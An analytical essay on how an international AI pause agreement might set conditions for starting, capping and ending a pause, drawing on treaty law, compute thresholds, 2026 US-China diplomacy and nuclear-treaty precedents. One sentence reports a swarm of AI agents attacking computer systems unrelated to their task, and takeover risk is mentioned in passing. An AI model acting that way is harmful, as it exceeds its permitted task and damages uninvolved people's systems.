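# Conditions in an international AI pause agreement: whether to fix them in advance, and who decides if they are met

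## What a pause agreement is and where conditions enter it

In an AI pause agreement, states agree to stop or cap the development of more capable AI for a time. No states have signed one. Researchers have drafted texts, but have focused mostly on what an agreement would forbid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that how an agreement would loosen or end has received little attention, and that some people see this gap as an obstacle to reaching any agreement.

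Suppose two states have stopped all large training runs, the long computations that turn data into a new AI model. Two years later, State A announces that its researchers have solved the safety problems that led to the pause, and that it is time to resume. State B has read the same research and disagrees. B may be sincere, or it may be content to let the pause continue because it is behind in AI, and A has no good way to tell which. Their agreement has to settle whether training resumes, on what evidence, and who decides.

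### Three places for a condition

A condition, in this setting, is a fact or finding on which something in the agreement depends. It can sit in three places:

- At the start: the pause begins when a developer reports an AI system that can do the work of its own research staff.
- In the limit: while the pause lasts, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- At the end: the limit rises once a council of safety experts votes that larger runs are safe.

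Not every agreement needs all of these. A pause that takes effect on signature has no starting condition. Some authors Finke discusses think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level of capability, and a treaty based on that view would have no ending condition.

An ending condition can also apply more than once. Finke, who calls it a relaxation condition, describes a series of gradual increases in the limit, each with its own test. Raising the limit far enough has the same effect as ending the agreement. Finke uses "termination condition" only for a test that ends the agreement permanently.

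Wherever a condition appears in the agreement, someone has to make a determination, a formal decision on whether the facts satisfy it. The evidence needed depends on the condition. Deciding whether a pause should start requires knowing what the newest systems can do, and policing the limit requires knowing what the world's data centres are running. Deciding whether the pause should end requires knowing whether safety research has worked, and Finke says how to establish that is an open problem. People will also try to influence the determination. Finke expects companies with money in advanced AI to try to satisfy the letter of an ending condition regardless of its purpose, and someone who benefits from the pause may spend just as freely to keep it going after the danger has passed.

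### Training computation and FLOP

Finke assumes a limit on the computation used to train a model. The 10^24 figure in the example above is the one in a 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the race to superhuman AI.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP ceiling applies to the total count over the whole training run. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to mix up.) For the language models now in use, a common rule of thumb gives the total as

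training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling in the example.

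Drafters measure computing capacity against the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about a month.

The parties to a pause worry about capability, but they write the limit in terms of training computation. Capability shows only after a model exists and someone has tested it, and testers can miss things, whereas a developer can work out the computation before a run starts. Large runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors have some hope of finding. And all else equal, more training computation has tended to produce more capable models.

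Finke says, however, that a computation ceiling will not pause AI development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms will keep improving. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, a fixed ceiling of 10^24 operations permits what would earlier have taken 2 × 10^24. A FLOP limit slows progress by removing one of its causes, but the parties may find that the limit they chose permits more capable models three years later.

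### Precise rules and standards that need judgement

Lawyers call a condition like "No run above 10^24 FLOP" a rule and one like "until it is safe" a standard. A rule fixes its content in advance and leaves only the facts to establish later, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of the content to whoever applies it.

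If the agreement between States A and B set the pause to end "three years after signature", they could disagree only about the date. If it set the pause to last "until it is safe", they could accept every fact in A's research and still disagree about whether to end it, because they might mean different things by "safe" or accept different amounts of risk.

Finke distinguishes two desirable qualities in an ending condition. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the parties have really dealt with the risk, and verifiability is how plainly everyone can see that it holds. The two generally conflict, because progress in research and in society's ability to withstand shocks is hard to specify unambiguously. A date is perfectly verifiable but carries no information about risk. The same is true of the compute limit, since a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP with a clever new method could be dangerous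 but permitted, while a harmless run just over the limit would be a violation.

How a state weighs these qualities depends on how much it fears AI. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed in order by preserving national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. But this ranking assumes that governments take AI risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. By Finke's reasoning, a government less convinced of the danger would care more about clear tests and being free to leave.

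Standards are attractive because states can sign them without agreeing on what they mean. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity is useful as long as nobody has to apply the phrase, but somebody would have to apply a standard in a pause agreement, probably when a lot of money and military advantage depended on the decision.

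The line between rules and standards is also blurry. The FLOP rule includes an implicit standard, because someone must decide what counts as one run, such as whether later fine-tuning adds to the total or whether a developer may train two models separately and merge them. A standard with a named judge, in turn, works much like a rule. If a pause lasts "until the expert council votes by two thirds that it is safe," anyone can check whether that vote took place. The council members then argue about safety, and the states argue instead about who sits on the council.

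### What treaty law supplies when the text has no answer

Suppose that States A and B wrote down no ending condition and no right to leave. Omitting an ending condition would not be unusual. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, lists criteria that would void the whole treaty. Mostly, they set terms for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

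The relevant background law is in four articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent.

Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

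Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, if one party commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. If there are more parties, the others may terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

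Article 62 allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations.

State A's options are poor. Article 54 requires B's consent, so B can keep the pause in force by doing nothing. A probably can't leave under Article 56 unless it can show an implied right to do so. Article 62 isn't much help if A argues that safety research has succeeded, because the parties foresaw that possibility and presumably paused because of it. Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to be used if a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That leaves Article 60, which creates an unhealthy incentive because A's best legal route out of the treaty is to find that B has cheated.

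So an agreement with no condition legally favours continuing the pause, possibly long after the risk has gone, though an agreement can also set its own default rule for a deadlock. But Finke assumes that no signatory has the technical means to switch off another's AI development, in which case a state that breaks the agreement mainly loses reputation. A state with no lawful way out may decide to accept that loss.

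### Where governments stood in early December 2026

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, had met three times that year and discussed AI each time. They had announced no limits on AI development, no conditions for starting or ending a pause, and no one to decide whether such conditions were met.

The Chinese and U.S. leaders agreed at the May summit to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Pressure to do more came, surprisingly, from the AI industry. On 12 September, within nine hours of each other, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

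Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the plan behind this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

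Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The September plan does set a standard, but it applies to companies, not states. Companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and third-party evaluators should confirm that they have. For states, Amodei sketched several levels of agreement, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival powers test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely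 fast to somewhat fast, and compared the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

The question of who decides came up immediately. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Amodei's company was currently winning.

Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, wrote to President Trump on 23 September, the day before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They asked him to seek a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause in development. They also wanted the governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes the letter in some detail but does not mention a threshold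 for the pause, a test for ending it or anyone to apply them.

The summit produced something much smaller. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese State Council published nearly the same sentences in English but kept the word "AI". The incident channel is the closest either text comes to a starting condition, because an incident would trigger a response. However, that response is only a message, and the fact sheet does not define an incident.

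The American side also set limits on cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which would be hard to reconcile with an international body ruling on whether a pause may end. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is domestic and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, voluntary.

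Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The readout from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua is vaguer (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement. "Major" and "under human control" are both standards, and neither account names anyone to apply them. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

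Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That lead makes a pause harder to draft. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. If they are right, Beijing would judge any proposed condition partly by how it would affect the gap between the two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

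## Fixing conditions in advance or leaving them to negotiation

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a pause, they would have to decide how much to settle in advance. They could write the limit and the test for lifting it into the agreement before anyone stops work, or they could stop first and work out the rest during the pause.

Proposals fix some terms in advance and leave others to be settled later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the source of the MIRI draft, sets a numerical limit but doesn't specify the test for ending it. Finke would fix a date five years after the start and have a new organisation write the conditions in the meantime.

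### The case for writing conditions early

A government that signs a numerical limit can work out what it is giving up. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a Chinese official could see that no company may train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also argue that numbers prevent later disputes over what a verbal standard means. But they call their own numbers guesses, and a clear limit can still have uncertain effects, since nobody knows how capable a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be in three years.

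Writing the conditions into the agreement also makes it harder for a later government to change them. Suppose State A spends four years on research to pass the test that both sides signed. By then State B has a new government, which wants to add another test because B is behind in AI. If the original test is in the agreement, B needs A's consent to change it. Scher and colleagues worry more about impatience, and would require consensus for changes so that states cannot relax the limits under short-term pressure.

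This protection depends on how precisely the condition is drafted. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on how states loosen their treaty commitments, lists informal ways to get around a text, such as reading an ambiguous term in one's own favour or withholding money from the treaty's institutions. If the test in the example were "a long record of successful safety research", B could say that four years is not long, without having to amend anything.

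Another argument for fixing conditions in advance is that AI may advance faster than governments can negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Their proposal therefore gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint from another and five days to answer it. Governments that wait until the danger is plain to start negotiating a limit may not agree on one in time. The counterargument is that rapid progress would also make conditions written in advance go out of date sooner. A test drafted around this year's methods could be irrelevant in two years, and the parties would have to negotiate anyway.

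Finally, states may be more willing to join a pause if they know when it will end. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, points out that states may refuse to commit if they expect their gains from a deal to change with circumstances. A fixed term protects them against this risk. A legislature that would reject an indefinite halt to its country's most profitable industry might accept a five-year one.

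But Finke warns that if developers are confident a fixed-term agreement will not be renewed, they can spend the remaining time preparing to scale up, and the parties might have to tighten the restrictions to compensate. Scher and colleagues object to short terms because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might also be too short. They would prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end early.

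### The case for waiting

The main argument against fixing conditions in advance is that nobody yet knows what the conditions should be. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on the scale of training, but say no one knows what scale would produce dangerous capabilities. They offer only illustrations of what might justify lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and say the details are open to debate.

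People who work on AI safety have argued online about whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan. Critics complained that it has none. They favour a "controlled takeoff", in which governments first bring the race under joint control and then allow slow, supervised progress, using the more capable systems for safety research. A defender answered that the draft sets up a governing body that can change the rules, and that this body could make judgement calls once researchers had credible evidence that a system was safe. The defender argued that anything more specific would be make-believe today, and that people who know more should decide later.

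One critic replied that if the body will eventually approve development based on safety evidence, people can already say something about which kinds of evidence would be enough. The critic also said that the draft's restrictions on AI research would slow the safety work needed to end the pause.

Both sides are partly right, because they use "plan" to mean different things. The MIRI draft contains a procedure for relaxing the limit, but no test that binds the people who run that procedure. A council member may refuse to lift the restrictions for any reason or none. The complaint about research is harder to answer, because if nobody can work towards meeting a condition, the ban is in effect permanent. The draft eases this problem slightly by letting its technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, though any council member can veto an exemption.

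Another worry is that companies will game the condition. Finke expects them to aim at the letter of it, and this expectation applies most strongly if they can read it five years in advance. Leaving the condition to later negotiation may only replace this kind of gaming with lobbying. Companies would have no text to aim at, but they would have a reason to lobby whoever will write the condition, and Finke notes that with a fixed expiry date, everyone knows when to concentrate their lobbying.

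A fixed number also goes out of date, and it is possible to say roughly how fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as algorithms improve. If that continued, a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall at the same rate:

limit after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

The compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and to 10^22 shortly after four. The MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring for runs below 10^22, so on this trend developers could lawfully and privately train models in 2030 that would have required breaking the limit in 2026.

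The drafters could write the falling schedule into the agreement, but progress is uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues also restrict research on algorithms for this reason. If those restrictions held, the threshold would become outdated more slowly.

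The last objection is that states do not like to bind themselves. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, and therefore to want a plausible way out. Helfer describes the general problem for drafters. If leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, will invest less in the agreement. But states may refuse to sign an agreement that is too hard to leave, or may sign it and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome. An online critic of the MIRI draft reported that regimes like it often broke down in war games, but did not describe how.

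### What scholars have found about fixed terms

States often bind themselves, but usually for a limited period. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of treaties. The typical agreement had a fixed term and allowed withdrawal, but had no escape clause, which would let a state suspend its obligations temporarily without leaving. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had fixed terms.

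*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) attributes states' use of fixed-length terms to uncertainty. For a sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, one group of coders judged what problem the states faced and another recorded what the text provided, so that neither judgement would influence the other. In about 60% of the agreements, later shocks could change who gained, or states could not tell how the deal would work until they tried it. States were more likely to choose fixed-length terms for these agreements.

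On this account, a fixed term can make a promise more believable. Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the dispute over shares would have been intractable in a permanent agreement, but that each side could accept the 1962 quotas because they were temporary and could be renegotiated. The states changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over the period. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through a series of short agreements.

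The United States and China face a similar dispute if Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept permanent second place in AI. An agreement with a term of a few years would let China sign without accepting second place permanently.

A long commitment can also be slow to negotiate. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in which each is tempted to cheat but fears losing the other's future cooperation. The longer they expect the relationship to last, the more they have to lose by cheating, so the deal is easier to enforce. But the terms they accept will also bind them for longer, so each has a reason to hold out for better ones.

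Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of international agreements and found that those without a fixed term had taken twice as long to negotiate. This may be partly because states choose permanent treaties for harder problems. Even so, the finding suggests that an indefinite AI pause would be difficult to agree quickly.

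*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that how long states commit themselves depends a good deal on the legal and institutional setting in which they negotiate, as well as on uncertainty. Few such laws and institutions exist for AI so far.

Evidence on withdrawal matters here only because a right to withdraw can substitute for a fixed term. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 142 randomly chosen treaties. According to Helfer, 60% had an exit clause, including nearly all the human rights treaties but fewer than half of the security treaties. The paper also found longer notice periods in treaties where states had more reason to cheat. Finke proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed. An AI pause would give its parties strong reasons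 to cheat, so four months is shorter than the pattern would suggest.

Escape clauses look less promising. Governments used the emergency protection clause in GATT, the main trade agreement of the period, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or face retaliation, but Helfer reports that both came to play a trivial role. In any case, a government can remove an emergency tariff afterwards, but a state that suspended an AI pause for six months to train a large model would still have the model when it returned to compliance.

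Most of this evidence comes from agreements whose failure would do serious but recoverable harm. If the coffee agreement lapsed for a year, prices would move, and the exporters could negotiate another one. People who want an AI pause generally think a lapse could do irreversible harm. Koremenos's findings are good evidence about what states will sign, but they can't show whether a five-year pause would be long enough.

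### What happens if the parties cannot agree

The parties may fail to agree on whatever they leave to later negotiation. The default rule then determines the outcome, so it can matter as much as the condition itself.

The MIRI draft sets no end date. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, acts only by consensus, so either country can keep the pause in force by refusing to change it. Finke's agreement ends after five years. If the parties cannot settle on conditions by then, they may agree to two more years or let it end. Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree on an extension, but the agreement would lapse without one, so either side can end the pause by refusing to extend it.

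Suppose a pause between States A and B comes up for review. Each government favours ending it with probability 0.7, independently of the other. The chance that both want to end it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the chance that both want to continue is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree.

The rule for deadlock changes how often the pause ends, even if the governments' opinions stay the same. If the pause continues under deadlock, both governments must want to end it, so it ends 49% of the time. If deadlock ends the pause, either government can end it alone, so it ends 91% of the time.

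Independent views are unrealistic, though. The two governments read the same research, which makes them more likely to agree, but their rivalry makes agreement less likely. The table keeps each government's probability at 0.7 and varies only how their views are related.

| Relation between the two views | Chance they disagree | Pause ends, if deadlock continues it | Pause ends, if deadlock ends it |
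|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent | 42% | 49% | 91% |
| As opposed as possible | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The last two columns always differ by the chance of disagreement. A good test for ending the pause would make the two views agree more often, so the default would matter less. If the parties cannot find such a test, the default will largely determine whether the pause ends.

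Agreement becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. A third council member with the same views would cut the chance of lifting the MIRI limit from 49% to 34%. Finke imagines an agreement among 33 states, made up of China and the members of NATO. If each were 95% likely to support an extension and decided independently, all 33 would agree only 18% of the time. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

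A default also affects the bargaining before any vote. If the pause continues when governments deadlock, a government that is content with the pause can demand something, such as access to chips, in return for agreeing to lift it. If the pause lapses instead, a government that wants out can make demands in return for staying. A state that is ahead in AI, and expects to be the first to want to resume, should therefore prefer a pause that lapses by default. A state that is behind has reason to prefer one that continues, unless it thinks it could catch up faster without a pause.

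The better default for everyone else depends on which mistake is worse. A pause that lasts too long means losing medical advances, growth and other benefits of better AI, but the parties can still end it next year. A pause that ends too early may allow something that nobody can undo. This favours continuing the pause by default, as long as the parties comply. But a government kept in a pause it no longer supports may withdraw or cheat, in which case the default protects very little.

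Continuing the pause by default can also let AI capabilities grow. Under the MIRI draft, any council member can block a stricter threshold as well as a looser one. The head of the technical body may tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council deadlocks, the emergency reduction lapses and the ceiling returns to 10^24. If algorithms keep improving despite the research restrictions, a government that wants more capable AI can get some of it by vetoing every reduction.

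### Two nuclear treaties with a decision date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 with a 25-year term. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed an unlimited term. Italy and West Germany were among the states that objected, because they were giving up the right to nuclear weapons without knowing what the next decades would bring. Koremenos cites these negotiations as an example of how uncertainty leads states to choose a fixed term.

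The drafters wrote that a conference would meet after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The decision required a majority of the parties, so no single state could block it, and the options did not include ending the treaty.

At the 1995 conference in New York, Canada gathered signatures from more than a hundred states in favour of extending the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several others wanted to extend it for rolling 25-year periods, which would have given states without nuclear weapons a recurring chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. A majority clearly favoured indefinite extension, so the conference adopted it without a formal vote. In return, the sceptics got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

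The treaty survived, but those states lost their leverage. The Middle East zone has still not been created, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without agreement on a substantive final document. A state asked to make a temporary AI pause permanent might remember this, and ask to receive what it was promised before it agrees.

New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, had the other default. It would lapse ten years after entering into force in February 2011 unless both countries agreed to extend it, and it allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

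During 2020 the Trump administration used the approaching expiry date to seek more from Russia, including a freeze on all nuclear warheads, and pressed for China to join the talks. It left office without a deal. President Biden took over about two weeks before the limits expired and agreed with Russia to extend them for the full five years. The limits therefore survived largely because the US election brought in a new president before they expired.

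The parties had then used up their only extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. The limits lapsed without anyone having determined that they were no longer needed, because relations between the two governments were too poor for them to replace the treaty.

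The number of parties probably explains part of the difference between the NPT and New START. The NPT had well over a hundred members and could rely on a majority, but in a two-party treaty a majority requires both parties to agree. An AI pause between the United States and China would have the same problem as New START, whatever its voting rules.

### Revision procedures and deadlines for writing conditions

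Drafters can also fix a number now and make it easy to revise. Scher and colleagues do this for the training limit. Their technical body tests models trained within the limit to see what a given amount of computation can now produce. It then proposes new thresholds, which take effect unless a council member objects. Changes to the agreement's basic purposes need a formal amendment, and all the parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

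The procedure may never be used. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the NPT or used the Outer Space Treaty's amendment clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model because it has an easier route for administrative and technical changes than for full amendments. Under an AI agreement with the same two routes, someone would still have to decide whether a tenfold increase in a training limit is a technical change.

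The alternative is to fix a date by which the parties must have written the conditions. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties were not yet sure enough of the science to commit to specific cuts and agreed to research the problem first. Ozone loss was slow enough that the parties could wait without restrictions. Finke thinks AI moves too quickly for that, so the limit on computation would apply from the first day and only the conditions for relaxing it would come later. By the time they wrote those conditions, the parties would have several years of experience under the restrictions, including evidence of how they affect safety research.

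Finke has the new organisation propose the conditions but requires the parties to approve them, so that it cannot impose a test they consider too lax or too strict. The default is again a problem, because a government that wants to resume AI development has a reason to reject every proposal if the agreement lapses without approved conditions, and so does a government that wants to prolong the pause if it continues instead.

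The agreement could avoid this by having the organisation's proposal take effect on the deadline unless the governments agree on something else. Then neither government could get its way by refusing to negotiate. But when they signed, both would have to accept a test they had not seen, from an organisation that did not yet exist.

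## Conditions that would start a pause

A government that refuses to halt AI development today might still promise to halt it later if a specified condition is met. Such an agreement binds the parties from the day they sign, but it does not restrict training runs until someone determines that the condition has been met.

NATO's founding treaty sets a condition in advance and leaves its members to decide whether it has been met. Since 1949 they have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and they have invoked that promise once. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies agreed that it would apply if the attacks had come from abroad. Although people around the world had watched the attacks, the allies took three weeks to confirm that they had. They did so on 2 October, after American officials had briefed them on classified evidence.

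A conditional AI pause is attractive because states give up little when they sign. A reader who commented on one of the proposals below noted that some countries might agree to larger concessions if they think they will never have to make them. The drawback is that the state whose systems meet the condition will probably be ahead by then, so it will have the most to gain from continuing development.

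### A pause that an expert panel declares

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a convention to govern what it calls the intelligence explosion. It uses the term for a period, perhaps only months or a few years long, in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. It describes the plan as work in progress.

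Under the plan, the United States commits in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once a threshold is reached. A panel of leading experts decides when that has happened, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines. Throughout the month, the United States hosts a convention where delegates draft treaties on further AI development and on other matters that fast progress would unsettle, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model.

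The panel should start the pause before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer threaten it by ordinary means, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. But it should wait until politicians can see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and until AI systems are good enough to help the delegates think.

This window may not exist if AI goes from unremarkable to uncontrollable in a few weeks, because a threshold late enough for politicians to accept could then be too late for safety. Forethought accepts that the plan helps mainly if the explosion builds up over several months or a few years, which it considers most likely. For a faster explosion, it suggests that governments could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the threshold is crossed. It also accepts that a month-long pause may be too much to ask if the leading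 country is only a few months ahead.

If benchmarks are guidelines rather than a fixed test, the experts can ignore any that become outdated. But the parties then commit themselves to whatever the panel thinks an intelligence explosion is. The same commenter could imagine the panel declaring one early because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was plainly not exploding. The commenter also worried that everyone might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers that build up gradually.

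China's role is a larger difficulty. Forethought expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions at the convention, for reasons of political feasibility. If China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, it is unlikely to pause its laboratories in exchange for the right to comment. But the month-long American pause doesn't depend on China joining, so it is easier to start than a pause that requires both countries to agree.

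### Failed tests as the trigger

An older idea ties the pause to test results. In 2023, outside evaluators had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's early Claude models for dangerous capabilities and found none, but it was unclear what a developer should do if a later test did find one. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed an answer for companies, in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
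2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches certain safety thresholds.

A model "fails" a test by showing the dangerous capability, so a high score counts as failing. The scheme has four versions, from weakest to strongest. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models under contracts that require a pause. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. The agreements and contracts may break antitrust law, because they involve competitors agreeing to stop producing something.

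Companies seemed open to the principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That agreement depends on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They want the threshold to be high, because a pause is very intrusive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They also leave open what makes another company's model "similar". A developer that wanted to keep working could therefore dispute both whether the pause had started and whether it applied to its own models.

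A treaty between states could use the same trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and other governments have set up to study and test advanced models, would decide whether the trigger has been met. Both the United States and China would need to join the treaty.

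Under the treaty, the institutes first set a level of training computation above which a model gets close scrutiny, so that they spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous. Earlier proposals for this level range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A model's crossing the level does not by itself pause its development, but the institutes or other public bodies then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses.

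This pause covers only one model, so a developer could start another, which would go through the same tests. The treaty therefore produces a general pause only if every model above the filter proves unacceptable, whereas in *Coordinated pausing* one failure stops similar models everywhere.

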